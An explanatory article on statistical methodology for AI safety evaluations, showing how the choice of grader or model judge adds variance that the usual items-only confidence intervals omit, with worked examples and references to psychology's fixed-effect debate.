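# Accounting for Grader and Item Variance in AI Safety Evaluations

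## How safety evaluations are graded and what the usual interval leaves out

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something its developer or a regulator doesn't want it to do, such as helping a user build a weapon or encouraging self-harm. In the most common form, the evaluator sends the system a list of prompts, and a person or another AI model marks each answer as harmful or safe. The published result is the share of harmful answers, sometimes with an interval around it. That share would be somewhat different with other prompts, and the resulting spread is called item variance. It would also change with another grader, because graders disagree about what counts as harmful, and this spread is called grader variance. Evaluators who report an interval usually account only for item variance.

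### One evaluation, two graders

Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, one of the simplest safety tests, uses 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm, violence and illegal activity, and a classifier that marks each reply safe or unsafe. Developers run larger tests with the same design. For the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI gave the model several thousand requests in six languages that violate the company's safety policy, and used a separate model to grade whether Grok had assisted or refused.

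The *system* is the AI model under test and its settings, for example Grok 4.20 with a particular system prompt. An *item* is one test case, here one of the 100 requests. The *grader* is the person or program that rates the answer, here the classifier or xAI's separate model. Graders are called "readers" in medical imaging and "judges" or "autograders" in machine learning. A *rating* is one grader's score for one answer, for example 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, so the mean rating equals the harmful share. The subscripts s, i and g stand for system, item and grader, and n_i, n_g and n_r are the numbers of items, graders and repeated runs.

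Suppose a system answers the 100 requests and the grader marks 10 answers as harmful. The harmful share is 10%, and the standard deviation of the 100 ratings is about 0.30. Dividing by the square root of 100 gives a *standard error* of 0.03, or 3 percentage points, which is roughly how far the share would typically move if the evaluator drew 100 new requests of the same kind. Extending 1.96 standard errors either side of 10% gives a 95% *confidence interval* of about 4% to 16%. If the method for computing such intervals is sound, 95% of them will contain the true value over many repeated studies. The percentage that actually do is the method's *coverage*. For example, if only 80% of the intervals contain the true value, a nominal 95% interval has 80% coverage.

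A second grader reads the same hundred answers and marks 16 as harmful. This grader is stricter about partial compliance, where the system declines but then supplies some of the information anyway. The same arithmetic gives a harmful rate of 16%, with an interval of 9% to 23%. The two intervals overlap, so a reader might attribute the difference to noise.

With 10,000 requests and the same two graders, the first grader's interval shrinks to between 9.4% and 10.6%, and the second's to between 15.3% and 16.7%. If the average across all graders the evaluator would have accepted is 13%, both intervals miss it, although both contained it with only 100 requests. The additional requests narrow each interval around one grader's opinion, which makes it less reliable as an estimate of how harmful the system is.

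### Crossed and nested designs

Evaluators can see disagreement between graders only if they use more than one, and what they can learn from several graders depends on which items each one rates. In a *crossed* design, every grader rates every item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes an example. The test pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe, and in the original evaluation two human annotators and a GPT-4 judge labelled the same prompts. Since the material was identical, any difference between their totals must come from the graders.

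In a *nested* design, each grader rates a different set of items. The XSTest design would have been nested if three annotators had divided the 450 prompts among themselves, 150 each. This requires only one rating per answer, but an annotator who reports many harmful answers may be strict or may have received more provocative prompts.

A large automated evaluation with a single model grader is a limiting case of the crossed design, with n_g = 1. The same grader scores every answer, so any peculiarity of that grader affects the whole result.

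### The items-only interval

The calculation in the example is the standard one:

standard error = (standard deviation of the item scores) / √n_i

95% interval = mean score ± 1.96 × standard error

The usual interval comes from textbook statistics, and it entered language model evaluation mainly through Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller, writing at Anthropic, observed that evaluators commonly reported only a score and put the highest in bold. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, had made intervals familiar for its own rankings, but most question-and-answer tests were still reported without them.

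Miller starts by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The goal is to estimate the system's mean score over that population, and the central limit theorem gives the standard error above. When every score is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to √(p(1 − p)/n_i), where p is the observed share of 1s, so a reader can work out the interval from just that share and the number of items.

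The paper went well beyond this one formula. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and Miller separated that randomness from differences between questions. Write B for the variance between questions in the system's expected score, and W for the average variance between repeated answers to one question. If the system answers each question n_r times, the variance of the mean score is

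(B + W/n_r) / n_i

In Miller's worked example, answers are scored right or wrong and question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Asking each question twice instead of once removes a third of the variance, and asking four times removes half. Repeats can never remove more than two thirds, because they don't reduce B.

Questions can also come in related groups. MGSM, a mathematics test, contains 250 problems, each in ten languages, so its 2,500 questions provide much less independent information than 2,500 unrelated questions would. Miller's clustered formula accounts for correlations within each group. On real data, it raised the standard error by a factor of 1.88 for MGSM and 3.05 for the reading test DROP. To compare two systems, Miller recommended using the difference between their scores on each question, which removes the effect of question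 difficulty common to both. A sample-size calculation suggested that new tests need around 1,000 questions to reliably detect a 3-point difference.

This analysis accounts for the sampling of questions and the randomness of answers, but it takes the score as given and has no term for the grader. The omission matters little for the mathematics problems and coding exercises in Miller's illustrations, since any competent grader will accept the same answers as correct. Harmfulness has no such answer key, so competent graders can score the same response differently.

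The formula does not capture a grader's overall harshness, even indirectly. A strict grader raises all the scores by roughly the same amount, which leaves their standard deviation roughly unchanged. The spread of the item scores does include a single grader's quirks about particular items, which look just like differences between items. But averaging over more items does not reduce the variance from overall harshness, as the variance formula for crossed designs shows.

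Miller's clustered formula works for a nested design with many graders if each cluster contains all the answers that one grader rated. With one grader, the entire evaluation is a single cluster, so the deviations from the mean sum to zero and the formula returns a standard error of zero. A crossed design with several graders has the same problem, because every item shares its graders with every other item.

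The official guidance has followed Miller's division of the noise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The standard deviation over √n_i gives a valid interval for the wider universe. That interval is too wide for the fixed benchmark, because its questions are then not treated as a sample. NIST also fitted a more elaborate statistical model to the results of 22 language models and split the variance into a part between questions and a part within them. The split has no separate part for graders, although NIST's distinction applies to them too, since an evaluator may care about one particular grader's verdict or about the verdict of graders of that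 kind.

Small samples cause a different failure that is easily confused with the grader problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, shows that intervals based on the central limit theorem are usually far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. Adding items fixes this but makes the grader problem worse, as the 10,000-request example showed. In simulations with 1,000 runs per setting, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also found that the coverage of the items-only interval fell as the number of items rose, because the interval narrowed while the variance from prompt wording and the choice of judge stayed the same.

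### What evaluators report

Messing also surveyed which sources of variance prominent benchmarks carry into their published uncertainty. The table condenses the part that concerns items and graders.

| Benchmark | What scores the answer | Items counted | Grader counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | Match with the correct option | No | Does not apply |
| SWE-bench (coding) | The software's own tests | No | Does not apply |
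| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | Exact match | No | Does not apply |
| HELM (many tasks) | Automated metrics | Yes | Does not apply |
| Chatbot Arena (chat) | Votes by users | Yes | Not separately |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | One model | Yes | No |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | One model | Yes | No |
| MT-Bench (chat) | One model | No | No |
| AILuminate (safety) | A fixed panel of models | Unclear | Varied, but absent from the published grade |

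None of the nine accounts for prompt wording, temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), or interactions between sources.

AILuminate, the one safety benchmark among them, comes closest to accounting for grader error. MLCommons, an industry consortium with which Messing is affiliated, developed it. A fixed set of safety models flags violations in 12 hazard categories, and the benchmark's technical paper gives upper and lower bounds for a score, based on how often those models wrongly pass or wrongly flag an answer. The public leaderboard shows only a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent", without the bounds. Messing's summary table lists AILuminate as counting item variance, but the fuller table in the appendix does not.

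Research papers are not much more forthcoming. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, drew 320 papers from a pool of 628 published between 2024 and 2026 and found 227 that compared systems using a model as judge. Nearly all of them (91.2%) named the judge, and 70.0% stated the number of items. Only 45.8% gave uncertainty of any kind, whether an interval, a standard deviation or a test, and 19.8% said whether the evaluation had been repeated. (The caption of Anand's table gives the base as 92 papers; the text gives it as 227.)

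A language model coded the papers for that audit. To check its accuracy, Anand had a person code 30 of them without seeing the model's answers. The two disagreed about one paper on repetition and about more on uncertainty, so Anand's abstract gives a range of 46% to 67% for uncertainty. If anything, the repetition figure overstates how many papers repeated their grading, because it includes papers that ran the judge twice only to swap the order in which it saw two answers. Repetition alone would also not be enough, because running one grader again on the same answers shows how consistent that grader is but not whether it is unusually strict.

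The audit covers model-judged comparisons in general. For safety results, the most important documents are the ones developers publish with new models, and these often express uncertainty in prose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, says in its summary that, in tests on harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". The summary doesn't give the size of that difference or indicate whether a second grader would have found it. It is more exact about factual questions, where it describes a small drop in accuracy as "within error bars". It calls a third result, from a test of automated influence campaigns, inconclusive, partly because the test measured success against simulated people.

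OpenAI gave figures in September 2026, when it described the safeguards of its Astra model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported only the two percentages. A gap of more than 32 points would probably persist under a different grader, but few differences between successive models are that large. In its May 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI does warn that it chose the test conversations for difficulty and that their error rates do not represent ordinary use. The main measure there is the share of answers that are "not_unsafe" under the relevant policy, which a grader has to judge.

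Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that AI companies usually plot error bars of one standard error to each side, which gives about 68% coverage at best, and often leave the bars unlabeled. Viewers tend to read such bars as near certainty. Doubling their width gives roughly a 95% interval, but if the interval reflects only variance across items, no fixed multiplier can make up for other sources of variance that nobody has measured.

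The omission is substantial where researchers have measured it. Disagreement between model judges about particular answers was the largest source of variance in Messing's safety data, and Anand estimates that resampling items alone understates the uncertainty by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8 on sets of open-ended questions. An evaluator who reports that 10% of responses are harmful has nearly always chosen one of several equally defensible graders. The evaluator could have used a different model, version of the grading instructions, or trained annotator. What should the interval around that 10% include if another grader would have been just as suitable?

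## The crossed model and the variance of a score

If another grader would have been just as suitable, the interval should include the spread that comes from the choice of grader. To estimate that spread, statisticians split each rating into parts with separate causes, then calculate how much of each part remains when the evaluator averages hundreds of ratings into one score.

### The parts of a rating

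Suppose n_g graders each rate a system's answers to all n_i items, and each grader rates every answer n_r times. Write Y_igr for the rating that grader g gives to the answer to item i on repeat r, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. The crossed model is

Y_igr = μ + I_i + G_g + (IG)_ig + e_igr

The overall mean, μ, is the harmful rate the evaluator would find if every acceptable grader rated the answers to every item of the relevant kind. Suppose it is 20%.

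The item effect, I_i, is the harmful rate for item i, averaged over all graders, minus μ. If 90% of graders would call the answer to one request harmful, that item's effect is 0.90 − 0.20 = +0.70. An item that the system plainly refuses has an effect of about −0.20, because almost no graders mark the refusal as harmful.

The grader main effect, G_g, is a grader's general severity. If the average grader would mark 20% of all answers as harmful, a grader who would mark 23% has an effect of +0.03. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had model judges classify answers for accuracy. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and judge design rarely changed that figure. However, switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points.

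The item-by-grader interaction, (IG)_ig, is a grader's particular reaction to one item. Suppose 40% of graders mark an answer about medication doses as harmful. The model predicts 43% for a grader whose severity is +0.03. But this grader used to be a nurse, regards the information as routine and always marks the answer as safe, so the interaction is −0.43.

The residual, e_igr, is the grader's inconsistency. If a model grader marks the same borderline answer as harmful in seven runs out of ten, its residual is +0.3 in those seven runs and −0.7 in the other three. With only one rating per grader and answer, the residual can't be separated from the interaction.

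A repeat here means a second rating of the same answer, so repeats don't capture the randomness in the system's answers. If the system answers each item once, that randomness is included in the item effect. Collecting several answers to each item would separate it from the item effect, as in Miller's formula.

Each effect has a variance across the population of items, graders or both: σ²_i, σ²_g, σ²_ig and σ²_e. If the evaluator chooses items and graders independently of each other, the effects are uncorrelated and the variance of one rating is the sum of these four variances. For ratings of 0 and 1, that sum equals μ(1 − μ), which is 0.16 when the harmful rate is 20%. This model treats the graders as a sample from a larger group. An evaluator who cares only about the verdicts of these particular graders would treat their severities as constants.

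### From one rating to the mean

The score is the average of all n_i × n_g × n_r ratings. Averaging each part of the model separately gives

score = μ + (mean item effect) + (mean grader effect) + (mean interaction) + (mean residual)

The variance of an average of k independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by k, so the remaining step is to count the draws behind each mean. The data contain many copies of each item effect, one for every rating of that item, but the copies are identical and there are only n_i different values. In the same way, every rating by a given grader contains the same severity, so the mean grader effect averages only n_g values. The interaction takes a new value for each pair of item and grader, which makes n_i n_g draws, and the residual takes a new value for each rating. Since the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add:

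variance of the score = σ²_i/n_i + σ²_g/n_g + σ²_ig/(n_i n_g) + σ²_e/(n_i n_g n_r)

The number of items appears in every term except the one for graders. Four graders produce 800 ratings if they each rate 200 answers and 8,000 if they each rate 2,000, but in both cases the evaluator has sampled the severity of only four graders.

The items-only formula starts from the spread of the item scores. With several graders, an item's score is the average of their ratings:

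score of item i = μ + I_i + (mean grader effect) + (mean interaction for item i) + (mean residual for item i)

Because the same graders rated every item, the mean grader effect is identical in every item score and drops out when the analyst subtracts the overall mean. The variance of the item scores is therefore, on average,

σ²_i + σ²_ig/n_g + σ²_e/(n_g n_r)

Dividing by n_i gives every term in the variance of the score except σ²_g/n_g. The items-only interval therefore correctly accounts for item, interaction and residual variance, but omits grader variance, which no amount of further data from the same graders would reveal.

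### A worked example

For example, a system with a harmful rate near 20% might be tested on 200 items by four graders who each rate every answer once. In this example, the item variance σ²_i is 0.10, the grader variance σ²_g is 0.001, and the interaction and residual together have a variance of 0.06. The grader variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so most graders would report an overall harmful rate between 14% and 26%.

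| Source | Variance of one rating | Variance of the score, 200 items | Variance of the score, 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.100 | 0.000500 | 0.000050 |
| Graders | 0.001 | 0.000250 | 0.000250 |
| Interaction and residual | 0.060 | 0.000075 | 0.0000075 |
| Total | 0.161 | 0.000825 | 0.0003075 |
| True standard error | | 0.0287 | 0.0175 |
| Items-only standard error | | 0.0240 | 0.0076 |

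With 200 items, the omission has a fairly small effect. The items-only interval extends 4.7 percentage points either side of the score when it should extend 5.6. Since 4.7 points is 1.64 true standard errors, the interval contains the true rate about 90% of the time if the errors are roughly normal.

With 2,000 items, the items-only interval shrinks to 1.5 points either side of the estimate, but the correct interval is still 3.4 points either side. The items-only interval extends only 0.85 true standard errors each way, so it contains the true rate about 60% of the time. With 20,000 items, coverage would be about 23%. The true standard error can't fall below √(0.001/4), or 1.6 points, unless the evaluator adds graders.

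The effect is larger in Messing's simulations, mentioned earlier, where the coverage of the items-only interval fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. Those runs used a single judge, prompt and temperature, and the interval did not account for any of these choices. Messing made the three variances similar in size to show the drop clearly, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of coverage in a typical evaluation.

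Psychologists have long had this problem with experiments in which every participant responds to every stimulus, such as a word or a picture. In an AI safety evaluation, items correspond to the participants and graders to the stimuli. *Power contours* (2019), a guide to sample sizes in psychology and neuroscience, explains that the number of stimuli and the variance between them limit an experiment's power, even with infinitely many participants. If an analysis ignores the variance between stimuli, its false positive rate rises with the number of participants and can approach 100%, according to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019).

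Treating all 800 ratings in the example as independent observations is a worse mistake than using the items-only formula. It gives a standard error of √(0.161/800), or 0.0142, which is half the true value. Owen (2007) proved in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* that resampling individual ratings produces this error in any data with crossed rows and columns. In the Netflix data Owen used, where customers rate movies, the naive calculation understates the movies' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 56,200, the average number of ratings that share a movie with a given rating.

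Owen's formula also covers graders with unequal workloads. The grader term becomes σ²_g × ν/N, where N is the total number of ratings and ν is the number of ratings supplied by each rating's grader, averaged over all ratings. If four graders supply 200 ratings each, ν is 200 and the term is 0.00025, as before. If one grader instead supplies 500 of the 800 ratings and the other three supply 100 each, ν is 350 and the term rises to 0.00044, the same as for about 2.3 graders with equal workloads.

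### Why a small component can dominate the score

In the example, graders account for 0.6% of the variance of one rating, but 30% of the variance of the score with 200 items and 81% with 2,000. The shares change because each component's contribution to the score's variance is its size divided by the number of draws behind it. Grader severity might therefore be the main source of error in an evaluation even when a study reports it as "under 1% of variance."

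Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured both shares on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that judges score from 1 to 10. Three models held ten conversations per question, and five model judges scored every conversation. Differences in judge severity made up between 18% and 22% of the variance of a single score. For an evaluation with one conversation per question and one judge, they made up more than 94% of the variance of the final result. With GPT-5.2 as the system, for example, the variance between questions was 0.634 and the variance between judges 0.339. Averaging over 80 questions reduced the first figure to 0.008, but the second stayed at 0.339 because there was only one judge to average over. (Zhu and colleagues treat the five judges as the whole pool, so in their formula this term disappears if all five score every answer.)

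A source of variance can also be large in a single rating but small in the overall score. In Messing's safety data, the residual made up 28% of the variance of one rating, yet adding five more repeats would have reduced the variance of the overall safe rate by less than 0.1%, because averaging over the existing 141 items, five prompts, three judges and eight repeats had already removed almost all of the residual. Going from three judges to one would have increased the variance by 106%, because the item-by-judge interaction would no longer average out across judges. Messing estimates that the safe rate has a standard error of 0.014 with the full design. This excludes judge severity because Messing treats the judges as a fixed choice.

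Even for a single rating, the item-by-judge interaction's share of the variance depends on the scale. Messing found a share of 44% using probabilities and 87% using log-odds, which stretch differences close to 0% and 100%. The formulas above require components on the probability scale because the harmful rate is an average of 0s and 1s.

### The difference between two systems

Evaluators often want to know whether one system is safer than another. If the same graders rate both systems on the same items, part of the error is common to the two scores and disappears when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. To see which part, add the system s to the model:

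Y_sigr = μ + S_s + I_i + G_g + (IG)_ig + (SI)_si + (SG)_sg + (SIG)_sig + e_sigr

S_s is the difference between the system's true harmful rate and the average. The system-by-item interaction, (SI)_si, covers requests that one system handles badly and another handles well. The system-by-grader interaction, (SG)_sg, is a grader's tendency to favour or penalise one system relative to others. For example, a grader might count every mention of a dangerous chemical as harmful, and so penalise a system that explains its refusals at length. (SIG)_sig is a grader's reaction to one system's answer to one item. With only one system in the data, these interactions cannot be separated from the effects of items and graders, so in the worked example σ²_i includes system-by-item variance and σ²_g includes system-by-grader variance.

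Now average the ratings of systems A and B and subtract. I_i, G_g and (IG)_ig have no subscript s, so they take the same values in both averages and cancel. The remaining terms are

difference = (S_A − S_B) + (difference in mean SI) + (difference in mean SG) + (difference in mean SIG) + (difference in mean residual)

The first bracket is the true difference. Each of the others contains one independent average per system, which doubles its variance:

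variance of the difference = 2 × [σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sg/n_g + σ²_sig/(n_i n_g) + σ²_e/(n_i n_g n_r)]

Anand derives this result for model judges and calls the bracketed quantity *relative* error, in contrast to *absolute* error, which also includes the main effects of items and graders. Absolute error matters when the evaluator compares a score with a fixed standard.

To continue the example, suppose that the system-specific variance is 0.04 of the item variance of 0.10, 0.0002 of the grader variance of 0.001, and 0.04 of the remaining 0.06. With 200 shared items and four shared graders, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 percentage points. It would be 4.1 points if each system had its own items and graders. With 2,000 shared items and the same four graders, the standard error is 1.2 points. Even with unlimited items it can't fall below 1 point, because σ²_sg/n_g doesn't depend on the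 number of items.

The cancellation requires the same graders as well as the same items. Suppose a developer tests a new model on last year's 2,000 items with four new graders and compares its score with last year's published score. The standard error of the difference is 2.4 points, about twice what it would have been if the new graders had also rated the old model's answers.

Miller's paired comparison accounts for shared items by subtracting twice the covariance between the two systems' item scores from the sum of their variances. In the crossed model, the part of that covariance due to items is the shared item variance. If the item scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half.) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing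 as a free gain in power and notes that perfect correlation would remove the variance. For more than two models on shared questions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects Miller's formulas to a mixed model with a random effect for each group of related questions.

Pairing reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a standard error computed from the paired item differences still omits the system-by-grader interaction. If the panel generally favours system A by 2 points, it adds about 2 points to the difference on every item and leaves the spread of the differences unchanged. With 2,000 items in the example, the items-only standard error of the difference is 0.7 points instead of 1.2, and its nominal 95% interval covers the true difference only about 74% of the time.

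The interaction can be large. On MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 beat the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B by 2.57 points when GPT-5.2 was the judge and by 0.42 points when Llama 3.3 70B was. Qwen, as judge, scored itself 0.11 points higher than GPT-5.2. If judges differed only in severity, the gap would have been about the same each time. The 95% intervals around the individual scores extended between 0.1 and 0.2 points either side and did not reflect this disagreement.

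Two of those three judges were scoring their own answers, which may make the example extreme. Han and Kim (2026) ran a broader test in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They had five model judges re-judge 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers from nine systems, then compared each judge's ranking with the one from human votes. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 across judges. Han and Kim acknowledge that, with only nine systems, random disagreement could also produce that range. Their breakdown by provider is better evidence of a system-by-grader interaction. Relative to human voters, three of the judges favoured systems from their own provider, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's.

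### A threshold or a comparison

Suppose a regulator permits the release of a model if fewer than 5% of its answers are harmful. One panel of graders finds a rate of 4% for the new model and 7% for the previous one. A stricter panel finds 6% and 9%. The new model passes with the first panel and fails with the second, although both panels find its rate 3 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. A third panel dislikes the new model's style of refusal and reports 10% for the new model and 9% for the previous one. With this panel the comparison also reverses, because the panel's severity depends on which model it is grading.

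The threshold decision therefore needs the full variance of the score, including the grader main effect. In the worked example with 2,000 items, the score would have to be 3.4 points below a limit for the correct interval to clear it, but only 1.5 points below for the items-only interval to do so. Near a limit of 5%, all the variance components would be smaller, because a 0/1 rating with a mean of 5% has a total variance of only 0.0475. But with a limit this low, a difference of one or two points between graders can still decide the result.

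Developers' safety reports often make comparisons instead. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model "produced fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8" in a new multi-turn test on election integrity. A grader's preference for one model's way of answering would affect that comparison a great deal, whereas general strictness about what counts as borderline would have little effect if the same graders assessed both models.

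Some benchmarks combine the two kinds of decision. Only the highest of AILuminate's grades is absolute, although Messing classifies them all that way. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the benchmark's technical paper, a system earns "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its responses violate the safety standard. The other four grades depend on the ratio of the system's violation rate to a reference system's, with "Very Good" for a ratio of 0.5 or less and "Good" for a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses the same bands, and applies the same evaluator and reference system with and without an attack so that the grades are comparable.

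An evaluator that wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand uses up the entire allowance for "Excellent". The ratio of a system's violation rate to the reference system's gives some protection against strict or lenient evaluators, but adding a constant to both rates still changes the ratio, though not the difference. Suppose a system has a violation rate of 2% and the reference system 4%, for a ratio of 0.5 and a grade of "Very Good". A stricter evaluator that added one percentage point to both rates would raise the ratio to 0.6 (3% against 5%) and lower the grade to "Good". If it instead increased both rates by half, to 3% and 6%, the grade would stay the same, but the difference between the systems would grow from 2 percentage points to 3.

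## Whether graders are a sample or a fixed choice

The variance formulas above treat the graders as a sample from a larger group, which suits claims that go beyond the graders used. An evaluator who writes "10% of the answers were harmful" usually means that competent graders in general would say so. The interval around that figure therefore has to include the spread between graders. The statement "our classifier marked 10% of the answers as harmful" describes only one classifier, and other graders' opinions don't affect it.

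### Two claims and their variances

Graders are a *fixed effect* if the result is only about the graders who took part, and a *random effect* if they represent a larger population. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a paper on reasoning experiments, defines a random effect partly by the researcher's intention to generalise. An evaluator can therefore analyse the same ratings either way, depending on what they want to claim.

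If the graders are random, the evaluator is estimating μ, the rate that all acceptable graders would report on average, and the variance is the one derived earlier:

variance (random graders) = σ²_i/n_i + σ²_g/n_g + σ²_ig/(n_i n_g) + σ²_e/(n_i n_g n_r)

If the graders are fixed, the evaluator is estimating the rate that this particular panel would report over all items of the relevant kind. The panel's average severity is now part of the quantity being estimated, so it contributes no error:

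variance (fixed graders) = σ²_i/n_i + σ²_ig/(n_i n_g) + σ²_e/(n_i n_g n_r)

The interaction term stays because the same graders would have reacted differently to other items. The items-only interval covers exactly the terms that remain, so it is correct for a claim about the panel.

With one fixed grader, the formula becomes

variance (one fixed grader) = (σ²_i + σ²_ig)/n_i + σ²_e/(n_i n_r)

With only one grader, the item variance and the interaction have the same divisor, so the data can't separate them. Messing likewise counts the interaction as part of the item variance when a design has only one model. The fixed claim requires only the sum of the two, so it is unaffected. The random claim also requires the grader variance, σ²_g, which can't be estimated from one grader's ratings.

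In the earlier worked example, σ²_i was 0.10, σ²_g was 0.001 and the other two components totaled 0.06. With 2,000 items and one grader, the 95% interval extends 1.8 percentage points on either side of the score if the grader is fixed and 6.4 points if the grader is random. When comparing two systems, fixing the graders also removes the system-by-grader term, and the result becomes "A is safer than B according to this panel".

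### The same choice for items

Evaluators face a parallel choice about items. NIST's February 2026 report, AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (on the fixed questions) from *generalized accuracy* (on all similar questions). The choice can change a conclusion. NIST points out in its announcement of the report, *New Report*, that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It leaves the choice to evaluators and asks them to state explicitly which accuracy their score represents.

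Neither the announcement nor the report's abstract mentions graders. NIST's three test cases (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite) consist of questions with known answers, so the choice of grader matters little there. An evaluator testing harmfulness has to decide separately whether to treat the items and the graders as fixed. In the example with 2,000 items and four graders, limiting the claim to those 2,000 prompts would still leave a standard error of 1.6 points from the grader term alone. Medical imaging researchers distinguish three such situations, depending on whether the result should extend to new readers, new cases or both.

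### The fixed-effect fallacy in psychology

Psychologists have debated this question since 1973, when Herbert H. Clark published *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. At the time, an experimenter might show 20 nouns and 20 verbs to 30 people and test which kind they read faster. The usual analysis treated the people as a sample but the words as fixed, and the experimenter then drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Clark argued that these conclusions did not follow, because 40 other words might have given a different result, however many people took part.

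Clark's remedy combined two tests. F₁ averages over the words and checks whether the difference is consistent across people, while F₂ averages over the people and checks whether it is consistent across words. The combined statistic is

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

which is always smaller than either. If F₁ is 12 and F₂ is 3, min F′ is 2.4, which would not normally be significant. With graders in the place of words, an items-only comparison of two AI systems corresponds to reporting F₁ alone. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), simulated such experiments and found that F₁ or F₂ alone could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. They also found that min F′ was too cautious when the words varied little.

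Social psychologists were slower to change. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, considered experiments in which participants respond to photographs of Black and white people. The photographs are selected from many that the researcher could have used, but analyses seldom accounted for this, partly because traditional analysis of variance made it difficult. The paper proposed mixed models with crossed random effects for participants and stimuli, the same structure as the crossed model for items and graders. It applied the method to well-known data sets, including Daryl Bem's 2011 experiments on precognition.

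The mistake can occur even in very large studies. Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, criticised an experiment that emailed more than 250,000 people using only 10 names associated with Black or white Americans. The experimenters had repeated the analysis with each name left out in turn, but Mitterer recommended a mixed model that accounts for variation between names. A safety evaluation with thousands of prompts and three graders likewise has many observations but few graders.

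One reply to Clark is that experimenters don't draw words at random. In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) pointed out that experimenters often match words for length and frequency, or show every word in every condition, which cancels out much of the variation between words. They considered F₁ sufficient in those cases. Having the same graders rate both systems is a similar precaution, but it leaves the system-by-grader interaction in the comparison.

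A more radical version of the reply is that if nobody sampled the stimuli, there is no population for a random effect to describe. This is right for some stimuli. A researcher who compares people's moods on all seven days of the week has no other days to generalise to. It is less convincing for nouns, because there are other nouns and the conclusion is supposed to cover them. Psychologists rarely draw their participants at random either (many are students who signed up for course credit), but they still treat them as a sample. Random sampling isn't strictly necessary for the random-effects model, as long as the researcher has no reason, before seeing any ratings, to expect the chosen words or graders to differ systematically from the others.

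### Are model graders a sample of anything?

Messing and Anand take opposite positions on whether model graders are a sample or a fixed choice. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random, because a benchmark could have used others, but treats judge models as fixed, because they are researcher choices "with no meaningful population to sample from". Messing still keeps the item-by-judge interaction in the variance and recommends reporting separately how much the score changes from one judge to another.

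Anand treats the judges as draws from a "universe" of acceptable judges, and argues that a claim about reliability has no definite meaning until the evaluator specifies that universe. The main universe is six current models that an evaluator would plausibly choose for a panel today. A wider set of nine adds a deliberately weak judge, an older model and a second copy of a model already on the panel. The estimated reliability depends heavily on which set the evaluator adopts.

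Messing is right that there is no register of judge models from which to draw a random sample. But there is no register of prompt wordings either, yet the analysis treats its five wordings, the benchmark's original and four paraphrases by Claude Opus 4.6, as random. The lack of a register therefore can't by itself justify treating judges as fixed and prompts as random.

A better argument for treating graders as fixed is that few models are suitable. An evaluator can create more graders by rewording the instructions, but in Messing's safety data prompt wording accounted for only about 4% of the variance, far less than the item-by-judge interaction. Rewording thus seems to add much less variety than changing the model. Messing calls the prompt figure a lower bound, because the paraphrases may have been too similar.

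Existing models may also not form a single population. In a check on the safety results, Messing found that the item-by-judge interaction made up 61% of the variance among three frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but 28% among three models with downloadable weights. An estimate of the interaction from one trio would be quite inaccurate for the other. This supports Anand's demand for a stated universe at least as much as it does Messing's preference for fixed judges.

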